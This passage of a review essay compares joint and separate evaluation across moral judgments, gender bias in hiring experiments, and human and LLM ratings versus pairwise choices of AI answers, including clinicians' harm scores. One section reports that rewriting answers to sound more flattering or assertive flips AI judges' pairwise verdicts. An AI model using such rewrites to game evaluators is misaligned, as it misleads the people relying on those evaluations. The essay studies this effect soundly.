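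Shu and colleagues accepted all three points and said that they had never claimed otherwise. They had claimed only that emotion plays a larger part in separate evaluation and cognition a larger part in joint evaluation. This answers Kaplan's objection as they report it, because a difference of degree doesn't require two separate selves. But preferences alone cannot establish their claim. Someone who prefers $500 each may be angry about the alternative or may calmly believe in equal shares, and the rating would be the same. Evaluability predicts the same reversal with no assumption about emotion.

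Milkman and colleagues concede that Hsee's experiments fit either explanation. Researchers could test the two by telling people who see a single settlement roughly how much money such disputes usually settle for, as Hsee did with the market range for compact-disc changers. If people then minded less about the neighbour, the missing information would be the more likely cause of the reversal. If they were still just as unwilling to accept $600, the emotional explanation would look stronger.

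Another method is to make deliberation harder. In an experiment that Milkman and colleagues describe, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) offered people chocolate cake or fruit salad while they were memorising a number. The cake was chosen by 42 percent of those memorising two digits and 63 percent of those memorising seven. If joint evaluation works by making people deliberate, the same task should make people who see both settlements choose more like those who see one. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that comparison is enough to make people choose what they think they should, since everyone had both options and most of those with the longer number still took the cake.

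Less emotional judgments are not necessarily better. Woodward (2014), in *Emotion Versus Cognition in Moral Decision-Making*, questions the contrast between emotion and cognition, drawing on neurobiology and the role of reward learning in emotional processing. If emotions partly reflect what people have learned from experience, anger at unequal pay may contain useful information about an employer. A method that reduces the influence of that anger could then make some judgments worse.

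Some of the benefit attributed to comparison may also come from thinking again. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract on pairs of morally equivalent cases, reports that people become more consistent when they can respond to the cases again. It compares a second round of separate evaluation with joint evaluation, and with joint evaluation after a prompt to check one's own consistency. This comparison is useful because people who see two cases together may spend longer on each. If a second look at each case alone has much the same effect, an organisation that wants more considered judgments could ask people to reconsider without choosing a comparison case for them.

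## Hiring: a candidate's record against a group stereotype

Hiring experiments can show whether people judge better with or without a comparison, because an employer eventually finds out how well a new worker does. The experiments on settlements and salaries can't show this, since no later outcome could prove either answer wrong. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) uses hiring to compare separate and joint evaluation of men and women. *Management Science* published the study in 2016, but the figures below come from the 2012 working paper.

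### A job with two rounds

To get workers with a record, Bohnet and colleagues first had 180 American college students, half of them women, do one of two tasks twice at a Harvard laboratory. Eighty students added up sets of five two-digit numbers, and the other 100 searched a grid of letters for 20 hidden words. The researchers chose these tasks because people commonly expect men to be better at arithmetic and women to be better with words.

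Other students then played employers. They learned each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They also read facts that were true of every candidate, such as that the candidate was a student from the Boston area, and these extra facts made gender less conspicuous. An employer could hire a candidate she had read about or take a worker drawn at random from the whole group. She earned $1 for every correct answer her worker had given in the second round.

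The researchers used only candidates who had scored 9 or 10, because they expected gender to matter most in close decisions. In separate evaluation, each employer read about one man or one woman. In joint evaluation, each read about a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 10 and the other 9. Employers in both conditions decided whom to hire, so the design avoids the switch from rating to choosing that complicates the drug experiments by Paharia and colleagues. But the number of options differed, so an employer choosing at random would hire a given candidate half the time in separate evaluation and a third of the time in joint evaluation.

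### Whom employers hired

In separate evaluation, employers hired candidates from the favoured group (men for arithmetic, women for words) 66 percent of the time. In joint evaluation, 32 percent hired the candidate from the favoured group, 31 percent hired the other candidate and 37 percent took the random draw. Bohnet and colleagues estimated how much a candidate's score and gender each changed the chance of being hired:

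| | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 10 instead of 9 | +10 points (not significant) | +46 points |
| Belonging to the favoured group | +17 points | +1 point (not significant) |

In the arithmetic task, 65 percent of employers who saw only the man, with a score of 9, hired him, but 44 percent of those who saw only the woman, with a score of 10, hired her. The result reversed when employers saw both candidates, with 57 percent hiring the woman and 3 percent hiring the man.

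The preference is clear in joint evaluation but less certain in separate evaluation. Only about 25 employers saw each type of candidate alone, and with groups that small, a gap of 65 to 44 would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Combining the two tasks gives better evidence for a gender gap in separate evaluation. The paper counts 554 employers, but its main analysis and a control experiment account for only 438.

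Comparing candidates clearly made employers give more weight to the score. The evidence that it made them give less weight to gender is weaker. That effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it was no longer significant once the analysis also allowed the effect of the score to differ between the conditions. Its estimated size stayed about the same, so a larger study might well confirm it.

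### Why a second candidate might help

One explanation is that employers find a single score hard to interpret, so they supplement it with their beliefs about men and women. A second score gives them something to compare it with. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *How Can Organizations Promote Gender Equality?*, Bohnet explains that a real alternative replaces the stereotype as the point of comparison.

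This is an application of evaluability, but an imperfect one, because every employer knew that the average was 10. In Hsee's study of exam scores, knowing the average was enough for evaluators to distinguish applicants just below it from those just above it. Bohnet's employers could see that a score of 9 was below average, yet most of those who saw the man with that score hired him. They may not have known whether one point was a large difference. Telling them the usual range of scores, as Hsee did with compact-disc changers, would test this explanation.

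Bohnet and colleagues also suggest that comparison makes people switch from intuitive to more deliberate thinking, or that employers revise their stereotype when a second candidate contradicts it. They describe the revision with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose that an employer thinks men beat the average at arithmetic by h correct answers and women fall short of it by h, but is unsure of the size of h. Let τ² be the variance that expresses her uncertainty about h, and σ² the variance of individual scores. If she sees only the woman with an average score, her estimate of h becomes

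σ²h / (σ² + τ²).

This is smaller than h but still positive, so she expects less from the woman than from a random worker and takes the random draw. If she also sees the man who scored one point below average, her estimate becomes

(σ²h − τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²).

She now prefers the woman to the random draw only if this estimate is negative, which requires τ² to be larger than σ²h.

That condition is hard to meet. Arithmetic scores had a standard deviation of about 3.1, so σ² is about 9.5. If an employer expects men to beat women by one correct answer, h is 0.5 and τ would have to be at least 2.2. She would have to be so unsure of her stereotype that one pair of candidates could convince her that women are better at arithmetic than men. Some employers may have reasoned like this, but probably not most of the 57 percent who hired the woman. The others may have preferred a worker with a known score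 to a random draw. The model leaves out this preference because it assumes that employers don't mind risk.

The model also assumes that the second candidate is drawn at random from his group. Bohnet and colleagues point out that the argument fails if the employer suspects that someone chose a weak male candidate to make the woman look good.

The control experiment tested whether employers disliked hiring women for arithmetic or men for word puzzles. Each of 110 employers saw one average performer and learned the score that would determine their pay, so beliefs about future performance no longer mattered. For arithmetic, 35 percent of employers who saw the man hired him, and 41 percent of those who saw the woman hired her. For the word task, the figures were 55 and 56 percent. This suggests that the gender gap in the main experiment came from beliefs and not from dislike, though about 27 employers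 per candidate may have been too few to detect a moderate dislike.

### Checking the choices against later scores

This study has an advantage over the others because its second round shows which facts about a candidate were worth using. Each additional correct answer in the first round predicted 0.85 more correct answers in the second round of the arithmetic task and 0.71 more in the word task. Gender did not significantly predict second-round scores in either task.

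Since the average score was 10, an employer lost nothing on average by taking the random draw instead of a candidate who had scored 10. An employer who hired a candidate with a score of 9 lost money on average. According to Bohnet and colleagues, about 51 percent of employers hired such a candidate in separate evaluation (presumably of those who saw one), compared with 8 percent in joint evaluation. They conclude that joint evaluation is both fairer and more profitable.

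The mistake cost an employer only 70 to 85 cents on average. With 80 workers, the study was also too small to rule out that gender predicted arithmetic scores a little. Among workers with the same first-round score, men got 0.42 more answers right in the second round. If that difference were real, it would halve the advantage of the woman with 10 over the man with 9. But in the word task, where the stereotype favors women, men also did slightly better than women with the same first-round score.

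It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment. In separate evaluation, an employer who disliked gambling could avoid the random draw only by hiring the candidate in front of her, even if that candidate had scored 9. In joint evaluation, she could hire the candidate who had scored 10. Employers who took more risks in a lottery task were less likely to hire a candidate they had read about, so attitudes to risk did matter. The researchers could have separated better judgment from risk aversion by asking employers in both conditions to predict each candidate's second-round score and measuring their errors.

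### When comparison leaves gender in play

The two candidates in joint evaluation always had different scores, so employers had something other than gender to go by. In *Breaking ties*, Chan, Rai and Wang studied what people do without such a difference. In May 2024 they had 451 Americans answer arithmetic, verbal and simple counting or decoding questions. Some participants then acted as employers and ranked four groups for each question: men and women with a college degree, and men and women without one. The higher they ranked a group, the more likely they were to be paid for the performance of one of its members. Other participants ranked the same groups by expected performance and could declare a tie.

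Male and female graduates performed about equally well, and most participants who could declare a tie for first place did so. Employers could not declare a tie, and they put male graduates first more often for arithmetic and female graduates first more often for the verbal questions. Some participants believed that one gender was better, but Chan and colleagues found that these beliefs did not fully explain the gap. Erlandsson's participants similarly favoured women over men only when they had to choose. The employers in *Breaking ties* ranked groups and had no individual scores, so the study doesn't show how they would treat two people with identical records. But it does suggest that a comparison offers little protection against a stereotype when employers have nothing else to go on.

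Seeing several candidates at once can also draw attention to the groups they belong to. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, had people rank slates of candidates for various professions and varied the share of women on the slate. Including equal numbers of men and women corrected gender bias for some professions, but people's preferences persisted for others. Everyone in this study compared candidates, so comparison alone was not enough to remove the bias.

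The bias can also favor women. Orzel's *Yet More Academic Hiring* cites an experiment in which 363 American academics evaluated descriptions of hypothetical candidates for university posts and preferred women by two to one. Because the candidates were fictional, they had no later performance to measure, so the experiment couldn't show whether this preference led to better appointments.

When candidates are compared, their order may also influence the choice. *Fragile preferences* tested this with language models choosing between job candidates. When the two candidates differed in gender, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the woman 54.8 percent of the time, but the candidate in its favoured position 92.8 percent of the time. Two other models of about the same age showed a similar pattern, but newer models may not. People are probably less sensitive to position, but Bohnet and colleagues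 do not report whether they varied the order of the man and the woman.

### Hiring several people at once

An employer can fill one job at a time or several together. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues studied this difference in six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants, reported in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (2020). Participants always chose from several candidates, so every choice was a joint evaluation, and only the number of people selected varied.

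In the first experiment, participants hired for a technology company with five vacancies. Each vacancy had three candidates, with at most one woman among them, and she always had a moderate amount of experience. Participants who filled one vacancy chose a woman 7.4 percent of the time, and those who filled all five chose a woman 18.0 percent of the time. The other experiments found the same pattern:

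| Choice | Women chosen by people selecting one | Women chosen by people selecting several |
|---|---|---|
| Authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology jobs, second experiment | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Technology jobs, third experiment | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Leader of a team in a business competition | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers at an academic conference | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The differences in the author experiment (p = .047) and the second technology experiment (p = .054) were close to the usual significance threshold, while the others were clear. Chang and colleagues argue that people tend to overlook diversity when choosing one person because it is a property of a group. In the third technology experiment, participants who were told that the company strongly valued diversity chose women about equally often whether they filled one job (36.5 percent) or five (37.1 percent).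 When the researchers swapped the genders so that most candidates were women, people who filled one job chose men less often than people who filled five. A later study, *The isolated choice effect* (2022), extends the finding to race.

Gender therefore mattered more when people made several choices together, but seemed to matter less when Bohnet's employers compared two candidates. In both cases, considering more at once let people see a contrast they would otherwise have missed, between two scores in Bohnet's study and between a mixed team and an all-male one in the other. This does not necessarily make people concentrate on individual merit. In the first technology experiment, some of the additional women were probably chosen over more experienced men.

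Whether those were worse choices depends on what the company wants and how well mixed teams work. The business competition could have provided some evidence, because it was real and participants earned a bonus if their team won. But Chang and colleagues tested whom people selected, not whether teams whose members were selected together did better.

### Evidence from real employers

Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a summary for practitioners, recommends evaluating candidates in groups to reduce gender bias in hiring and promotion. Bohnet and colleagues think the method would help most with promotions, because companies already compare applicants for junior jobs but usually consider employees for promotion one at a time.

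The experiment is a narrow basis for this advice. The students acting as employers had one relevant number for each candidate, measured on the task they were hiring for. A manager has to weigh references, interviews and past projects, and a stereotype may already have influenced some of these. Comparing two biased performance reviews side by side could make the difference between them look more meaningful than it is.

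No one appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment, or a trial that randomly assigned real employers to consider candidates separately or together. The nearest evidence on promotion is *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, which draws on the same argument about evaluability and reports smaller racial disparities among academics when evaluators consider several candidates at once. Chang and colleagues called for field studies, especially ones that compare hiring decisions made on separate occasions with decisions made together.

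### Judging people without a second round

Someone deciding which of two people behaved worse may also rely on a stereotype when the conduct is hard to assess. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answer by describing the same fraud twice, once with a male defendant and once with a female one, and seeing whether people recommend different punishments. If gender affects the punishment less when people judge the defendant alongside another one, comparison has reduced a bias, provided everyone agrees that gender should not count.

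Such a test can't show whether the punishments are right, because no later score measures how much someone deserved. In the hiring experiment, the second round showed that the first-round score was worth using and gender was not. In a moral case, people have to decide through argument what should count. The number of deaths in the train dilemmas is as easy to compare as two test scores, but people disagree about whether it should determine the right choice. Comparison may lead them to give such a number more weight, whether or not they should.

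Employers could also turn down both candidates by choosing the random draw, and more than a third did. A question about which of two people behaved worse doesn't let the respondent choose neither, much like the train dilemmas without the option of doing nothing.

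## Rating and ranking the same AI answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early direct test, reported that absolute ratings and pairwise choices disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs of AI answers. If the two formats measured the same thing, the answer with the higher rating would normally win the comparison.

Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, wrote five answers to each of a set of instructions that people might give an AI assistant. In the rating task, a separate evaluation, people saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. In the ranking task, a joint evaluation, people saw two answers to the same instruction and chose the better one or called them equal. The guidelines for both tasks mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and allowed for personal judgment.

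The researchers used 500 pairs of answers in both tasks, with four people judging each item. They also collected ratings and choices for 42,000 pairs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was then much cheaper than GPT-4. The model judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

Of the 26 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 13 gave ratings and the other 13 made choices. Like most of the experiments on moral cases, the study compares groups, so it can't show that any one person applied different standards in the two formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the ratings and rankings as coming from the same annotators.

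### Ties and reversals

To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of scores into a choice. An answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and two answers with a 4 tied. They counted a disagreement whenever this verdict differed in any way from the verdict in the ranking task. The rate was 59.4 percent for people and 58 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, according to their table of results. (The paper's introduction has the two figures the wrong way round.)

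This count treats a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement, just like two opposite winners. The published table allows a finer division, in percent of all comparisons:

| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |

About three quarters of the disagreements between people's ratings and rankings involved a tie. Another 14.2 percent of the comparisons were reversals, in which one answer had the higher score but the other won the choice. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34 percent of the time for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

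Some of the ties have little to do with what people thought of the answers. Roughly 80 percent of the scores were above 4, so most answers shared three points of the scale. The researchers pooled three people's judgments of each answer and describe rounding the average score to a whole number. If they did so here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both become 5 and count as a tie. People ranking the answers were also instructed to use the "equal" option sparingly, while people rating them one at a time had no reason to avoid repeating a score. The ratings unsurprisingly produced more ties (41 percent) than the choices (31 percent).

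### Ordinary disagreement between people

People who do the same task also disagree with each other, so a difference between formats means little without a measure of that disagreement. Bansal and colleagues measured it for the ranking task by comparing the majority verdict of three people with the verdict of a fourth. Identical verdicts scored 1, a tie against a winner scored 0.5, and opposite winners scored 0. The average was 62.7 percent.

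The same scoring can be applied to the comparison between formats:

agreement = same verdict + ½ × one-sided ties = 40.6 + ½ × 45.0 = 63.1 percent.

So a verdict from ratings matched a verdict from choices about as well as one person's choice matched the choices of three others. The headline figure of 60 percent does not show this, because it includes no credit for ties and has no baseline for comparison.

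The format may still make a difference. The comparison between formats pools three people's verdicts on each side, which removes some of the noise. If the format didn't matter, two pooled verdicts should therefore agree more often than a pooled verdict and a single person's. A fair baseline would need two separate groups of three people doing the same task, but each item had only four people. The researchers found that their result hardly changed when they pooled a different three of the four, but any two such groups share at least two people.

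Agreement of 63 percent is also low in absolute terms. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and winners would have an agreement of about 56 percent, so people in this study agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, whichever format they used. One reason is that all the answers came from the same model and were often of similar quality. The scores of the two answers differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats led to the same winner, and 1.28 points when they led to opposite winners. For comparison, one person's score for an answer differed by an average of 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others.

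Agreement is higher when answers are easier to tell apart. In an earlier study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which *MindTailor* (2026) uses as a reference point, people agreed with each other on about 63 percent of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict, and on 81 percent when ties were left out. Those answers came from several models, some much stronger than others. In the Alpaca study, where the answers were harder to tell apart, agreement between formats was only 66 percent, also without ties.

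The reversals in the Alpaca study also rest on much less evidence per pair than those in the moral experiments. Paharia and colleagues had dozens of people judge each version of the drug sale, so chance probably doesn't explain the change in order. Each Alpaca reversal rests on only three people per format, so many of the 14.2 percent could disappear if other people judged the same answers. The two formats often give different labels in practice, but the study doesn't show how many of those differences come from the format.

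### Scoring two answers side by side

Bansal and colleagues added a third procedure, joint rating, in which people saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7. Any systematic difference between the joint and separate ratings should therefore come from seeing the other answer.

The joint ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 comparisons, almost exactly as often as the choices did. This similarity isn't enough to show that seeing the second answer causes nearly all of the disagreement and that choosing adds none. The paper doesn't divide the 58 percent into ties and reversals, and it has no second round of separate ratings to show how often new raters would disagree using the same procedure. If noise alone produced disagreement on half the pairs or more, almost any two procedures would look equally inconsistent. The researchers also don't compare the joint ratings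 with the choices, which would show the effect of the response format when raters see both answers.

The researchers think that people pay attention to different qualities in each format. To explore this, they asked separate groups to explain their ratings or choices for 50 pairs of answers. One pair responded to an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and two people's names. One answer was short and plain, and the other was a longer story that broke more of the rules. People who rated each answer on its own checked it against the instruction, and gave the plain answer a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three people who saw both answers preferred the story, and one of them called the plain answer boring in comparison.

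Evaluability could explain this. A rater can check a word limit by looking at one answer alone, but may not find an answer dull until she sees a livelier one. The instruction was explicit about the rules, so the example also shows that comparing answers does not always draw raters' attention to what matters most.

In another pair, both answers were adequate. The people who rated the answers separately mostly explained why each one met the requirements, and gave them a 6 and a 7. Those who chose between them looked for differences, and two out of three picked the answer with the lower score. But when one answer to a factual question was right and the other wrong, both formats gave the same result for the same reason.

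These explanations are plausible, but a handful of examples isn't enough to tell how common each pattern is. The paper's abstract also conflicts with its "peeling" example. According to the abstract, people favour denser answers when they rate and accuracy when they choose. In the example, people penalised the dense answer when they rated and preferred it when they chose.

### Which system looks better

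The format also affected which AI system seemed to have improved more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of Alpaca's 64 answers to each instruction. People compared the selected answers with an older OpenAI model's answers on 553 new instructions, either by choosing or by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each selection method added to Alpaca's win rate.

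| How people judged the answers | Selected using ratings | Selected using choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

People who chose between answers clearly preferred the system built on choices. Those who rated answers found almost no difference between the systems, as a gap of 0.7 points is well within chance for 553 instructions. The human results therefore don't show a reversal between the two formats.

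With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator and a different type of reward model, the order did reverse. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, the system built on ratings won 47.7 percent of comparisons, against 42.0 percent for the system built on choices. When it chose between answers, the figures were 43.9 and 47.3 percent. The result was similar when the researchers converted the ratings to choices before training, so the difference did not come only from the training method. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels. Each system may simply have learned to produce answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo judges favourably in one format, which would explain why it did better when evaluated in that format.

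### Irrelevant features

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to provide, and researchers call a model in this role an AI judge. Researchers can test what changes an AI judge's verdict by having it assess thousands of slightly altered answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this with features that should not affect the verdict.

The researchers began with human-evaluated answers from six models to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Four AI judges compared pairs of answers and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and told it not to change the facts or correct any errors. After the rewriting, the losing answer won about 35 percent of the pairwise comparisons, but its absolute score overtook its rival's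 in only 9 percent of cases. The three features had almost the same effect, and large judges were not consistently better than small ones.

These figures can't be checked against an independent standard, since a politer or more confident answer may be better in some conversations. A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a computer could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When two answers followed the rules equally well and differed only in style, the judges gave them the same absolute score 85 to 93 percent of the time. In pairwise comparisons, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, although ties were allowed.

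Absolute scores might be stable only because they are coarse. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 7 will rarely change its scores, even when answers differ in quality. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection. They created answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and made them sound more assertive. The two larger judges then became much worse at picking the correct answer in pairwise comparisons, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. Their absolute scores still separated the answers about as well as before, so for rules this clear, the scores were both steadier and more accurate than pairwise comparisons.

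When options are about equal on the relevant features, comparing them can make an irrelevant feature decisive. The employers in *Breaking ties* similarly turned to gender when they had to rank groups that performed about equally well. The AI judges did not have to pick a winner, which suggests that being shown two answers is enough to push them toward picking one.

The other answers shown also affected the ranking. When Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, ranked three answers together, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7.1 or 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the replaced answer's position in the list. Comparison cases cause a similar but larger problem for juries. Scores given to one answer at a time can't be affected by the other answers.

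All the judges in these tests were Llama and Qwen models from about 2024, which newer models have long since surpassed. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because those models favoured answers in certain positions and because OpenAI models had written or altered the test material. The results may not apply to current judges, and they are only indirect evidence about people.

### Unstable winners

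The winner of a pairwise comparison can also change when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and score each answer alone 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. The figure was above 20 percent for about a quarter of the tasks and reached 56 percent in the worst case. It could exceed 50 percent because a judge could also declare a tie.

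The two answers' separate scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and both answers typically scored above 9. Yagubyan concludes that choosing between two answers can make them appear to differ in quality when they do not.

Absolute scores were also unreliable. About 45 percent of their variation came from the same judge scoring the same answer differently on repeated trials, so a single score was uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction. Averaging 50 scores removes most of this noise, but a company that collects one score per answer gets all of it. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, so some of the changed choices may reflect a preference for the first or second position.

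The averages hide large differences between tasks. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 tasks, and the other did so on 10. A verdict that never changes isn't random, even if both answers score above 9. The judge may be responding to a real difference that the scores hide because they cluster near the top of the scale, or it may have a consistent bias towards something irrelevant. Telling which explanation is right requires an independent measure of which answer is better.

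### The case for pairwise judgments

Landesberg (2026) used such a measure in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by choosing between the two. Each answer already had a reference score from an earlier evaluation. The absolute scores tied on 59.8 percent of the pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the possible values, while the choices tied on 3.9 percent. If a tie counts as half right, the absolute scores identified the better answer 60.5 percent of the time and the choices 80.6 percent.

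The pairs that tied when the answers were scored separately are the most informative. In 3,662 of them, the reference scores favoured one answer. GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it compared these answers, and its picks matched the reference scores 78.5 percent of the time. By that standard, many of the differences that separate scoring missed were real.

This doesn't contradict Tripathi and colleagues, who built pairs of equal quality, so a tie was the correct verdict. For most of Landesberg's pairs, a tie meant that a difference in quality had been missed. A format that avoids ties will do badly on equal answers and well on unequal ones, so we can't judge which format is better from the number of ties alone.

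The advantage of choices has limits. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which makes the task easier. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and if they share a bias with GPT-5, its choices will look more accurate than they are. Pairwise comparison did worse than absolute scoring in stricter tests that required picking the best of four answers and accounted for each method's cost, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

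Other recent results also tend to favor comparison. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash on almost 4,900 records with human ratings. On most measures, the models' rankings matched the human rankings more closely when the models compared records than when they scored them, by up to about four percentage points. Gemini-3.5-Flash did equally well either way on one measure. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise judgments as generally more stable and closer to human judgment, but notes that they can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

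Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that unstable choices matter less than they seem to. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If the strengths of two items differ by 0.2, the stronger one wins only 55 percent of the time, so a changed verdict is weak evidence about the judge. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95 percent of the time, and a changed verdict is good evidence of an error. Judges that change their minds mostly about close pairs can therefore still produce a good overall ranking.

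They tested this with school texts that teachers had compared for readability and with graded student essays. When they swapped the order of two school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66 percent of the closest pairs and 96 percent of the most unequal ones. Its ranking of all the texts correlated at .83 with the teachers' ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a much weaker judge, kept its verdict for only 22 percent of all pairs, but its ranking still correlated at .68.

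This is a good answer to the worry about coin flips if the aim is to rank many items using many comparisons. It helps less if someone relies on a single verdict about one pair, because there are no other verdicts to average out the error. It also doesn't address biases, such as a preference for assertive answers, that push many verdicts in the same direction and would distort the ranking too.

The best evidence on human judges comes from a study of art. Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Each category had five experts, who both rated and compared its paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from ratings (.697). Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. This design avoids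 the main weakness of the Alpaca study, though greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, since experts who share a prejudice will also agree. The researchers still found the ratings useful, because comparisons alone could not show how good a painting was on the five-point scale.

### Quality and harm

These studies all measure general quality or something further from harm, such as formatting or readability. In the Alpaca study, harmlessness was one of three criteria that people combined into a single verdict, and the published examples are everyday tasks such as summarising the history of a video game. The results don't show how people would have rated or ranked the answers for harm alone. Bansal and colleagues leave the effect of the format on harmfulness to future research.

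Overall judgments of AI answers may contain almost no information about harm. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined which errors lower people's overall scores for AI answers. Factual errors lowered scores less than one might expect, and harmful answers were too rare for the researchers to see an effect. Yagubyan's 29 tasks included two on ethics. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on them, while GPT-4.1-mini departed from its usual verdict 27 percent of the time. Two tasks are far too few to show whether moral questions differ from other questions.

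The format could matter more or less for harm than for quality. People agreed on factual questions in both formats, and an answer that recommends a lethal dose is probably as easy to recognise alone as a wrong factual answer. But a rater may notice a missing warning only when the other answer includes it.

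## Clinicians who choose an answer and rate both for harm

In the Alpaca study, different people gave the ratings and the choices, and harmlessness was one of several criteria behind a single verdict. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. The data include 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries.

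The clinicians picked the better of two answers to the same question and scored both from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding harmful or dangerous recommendations). A score of −2 means an answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 means it has notable problems and could mislead. Elhassan and colleagues count both scores as failures. A score of 0 means mixed adequacy, +1 means a good answer, and +2 means a strong one.

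The paper concludes that clinicians' choices are a poor proxy for safety, as did an earlier version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, which had 18,685 choices. But when clinicians scored two answers differently for harm, they nearly always chose the one they had scored as less harmful.

### Worse and no better

For each criterion k, Elhassan and colleagues subtract the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one:

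Δₖ = sₖ(chosen) − sₖ(rejected)

The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which Δₖ is negative, meaning the clinician chose the answer she had scored lower. The safety non-informativeness rate also includes ties, where Δₖ is zero. Both rates come from about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, roughly a fifth of the total.

On harmlessness, the contradiction rate was 4.0 percent and the non-informativeness rate 46.0 percent, over 5,162 comparisons. Subtracting one from the other shows that 42.0 percent were ties. The same subtraction works for the other criteria:

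| Score of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy | Handling of uncertainty | Clinical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 39.1% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Leaving out ties, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less harmful 93 percent of the time. The non-informativeness rate was 46 percent, mostly because 42 percent of comparisons were ties. If clinicians had always chosen the less harmful answer in the other 58 percent, the contradiction rate would have been zero and the non-informativeness rate 42 percent. If their choices had nothing to do with harm, those comparisons would have split evenly, giving a contradiction rate of 29 percent and a non-informativeness rate of 71 percent.

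The 46 percent rate means that a developer often learns nothing about harm from a clinician's choice, since the choice alone doesn't reveal whether the two answers differed in harm. Only the 4 percent rate, which is small, is relevant to whether clinicians like harmful answers.

Some ties may be between two harmless answers, such as answers about a routine prescription, and a clinician should then choose on other grounds. Others may be between two equally dangerous answers, and the choice then leaves out the most important fact about them. Elhassan and colleagues do not report how many ties were of each kind. As in the Alpaca study, some ties may also occur only because the scale is coarse.

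### Scores that follow the choice

A clinician's choice and harm scores may agree partly because the same person gave both. Clinicians who choose an answer first may then score it generously on everything, including harmlessness, while those who score first may choose whichever answer got more points. Either habit would lower the contradiction rate without making the harm scores more accurate.

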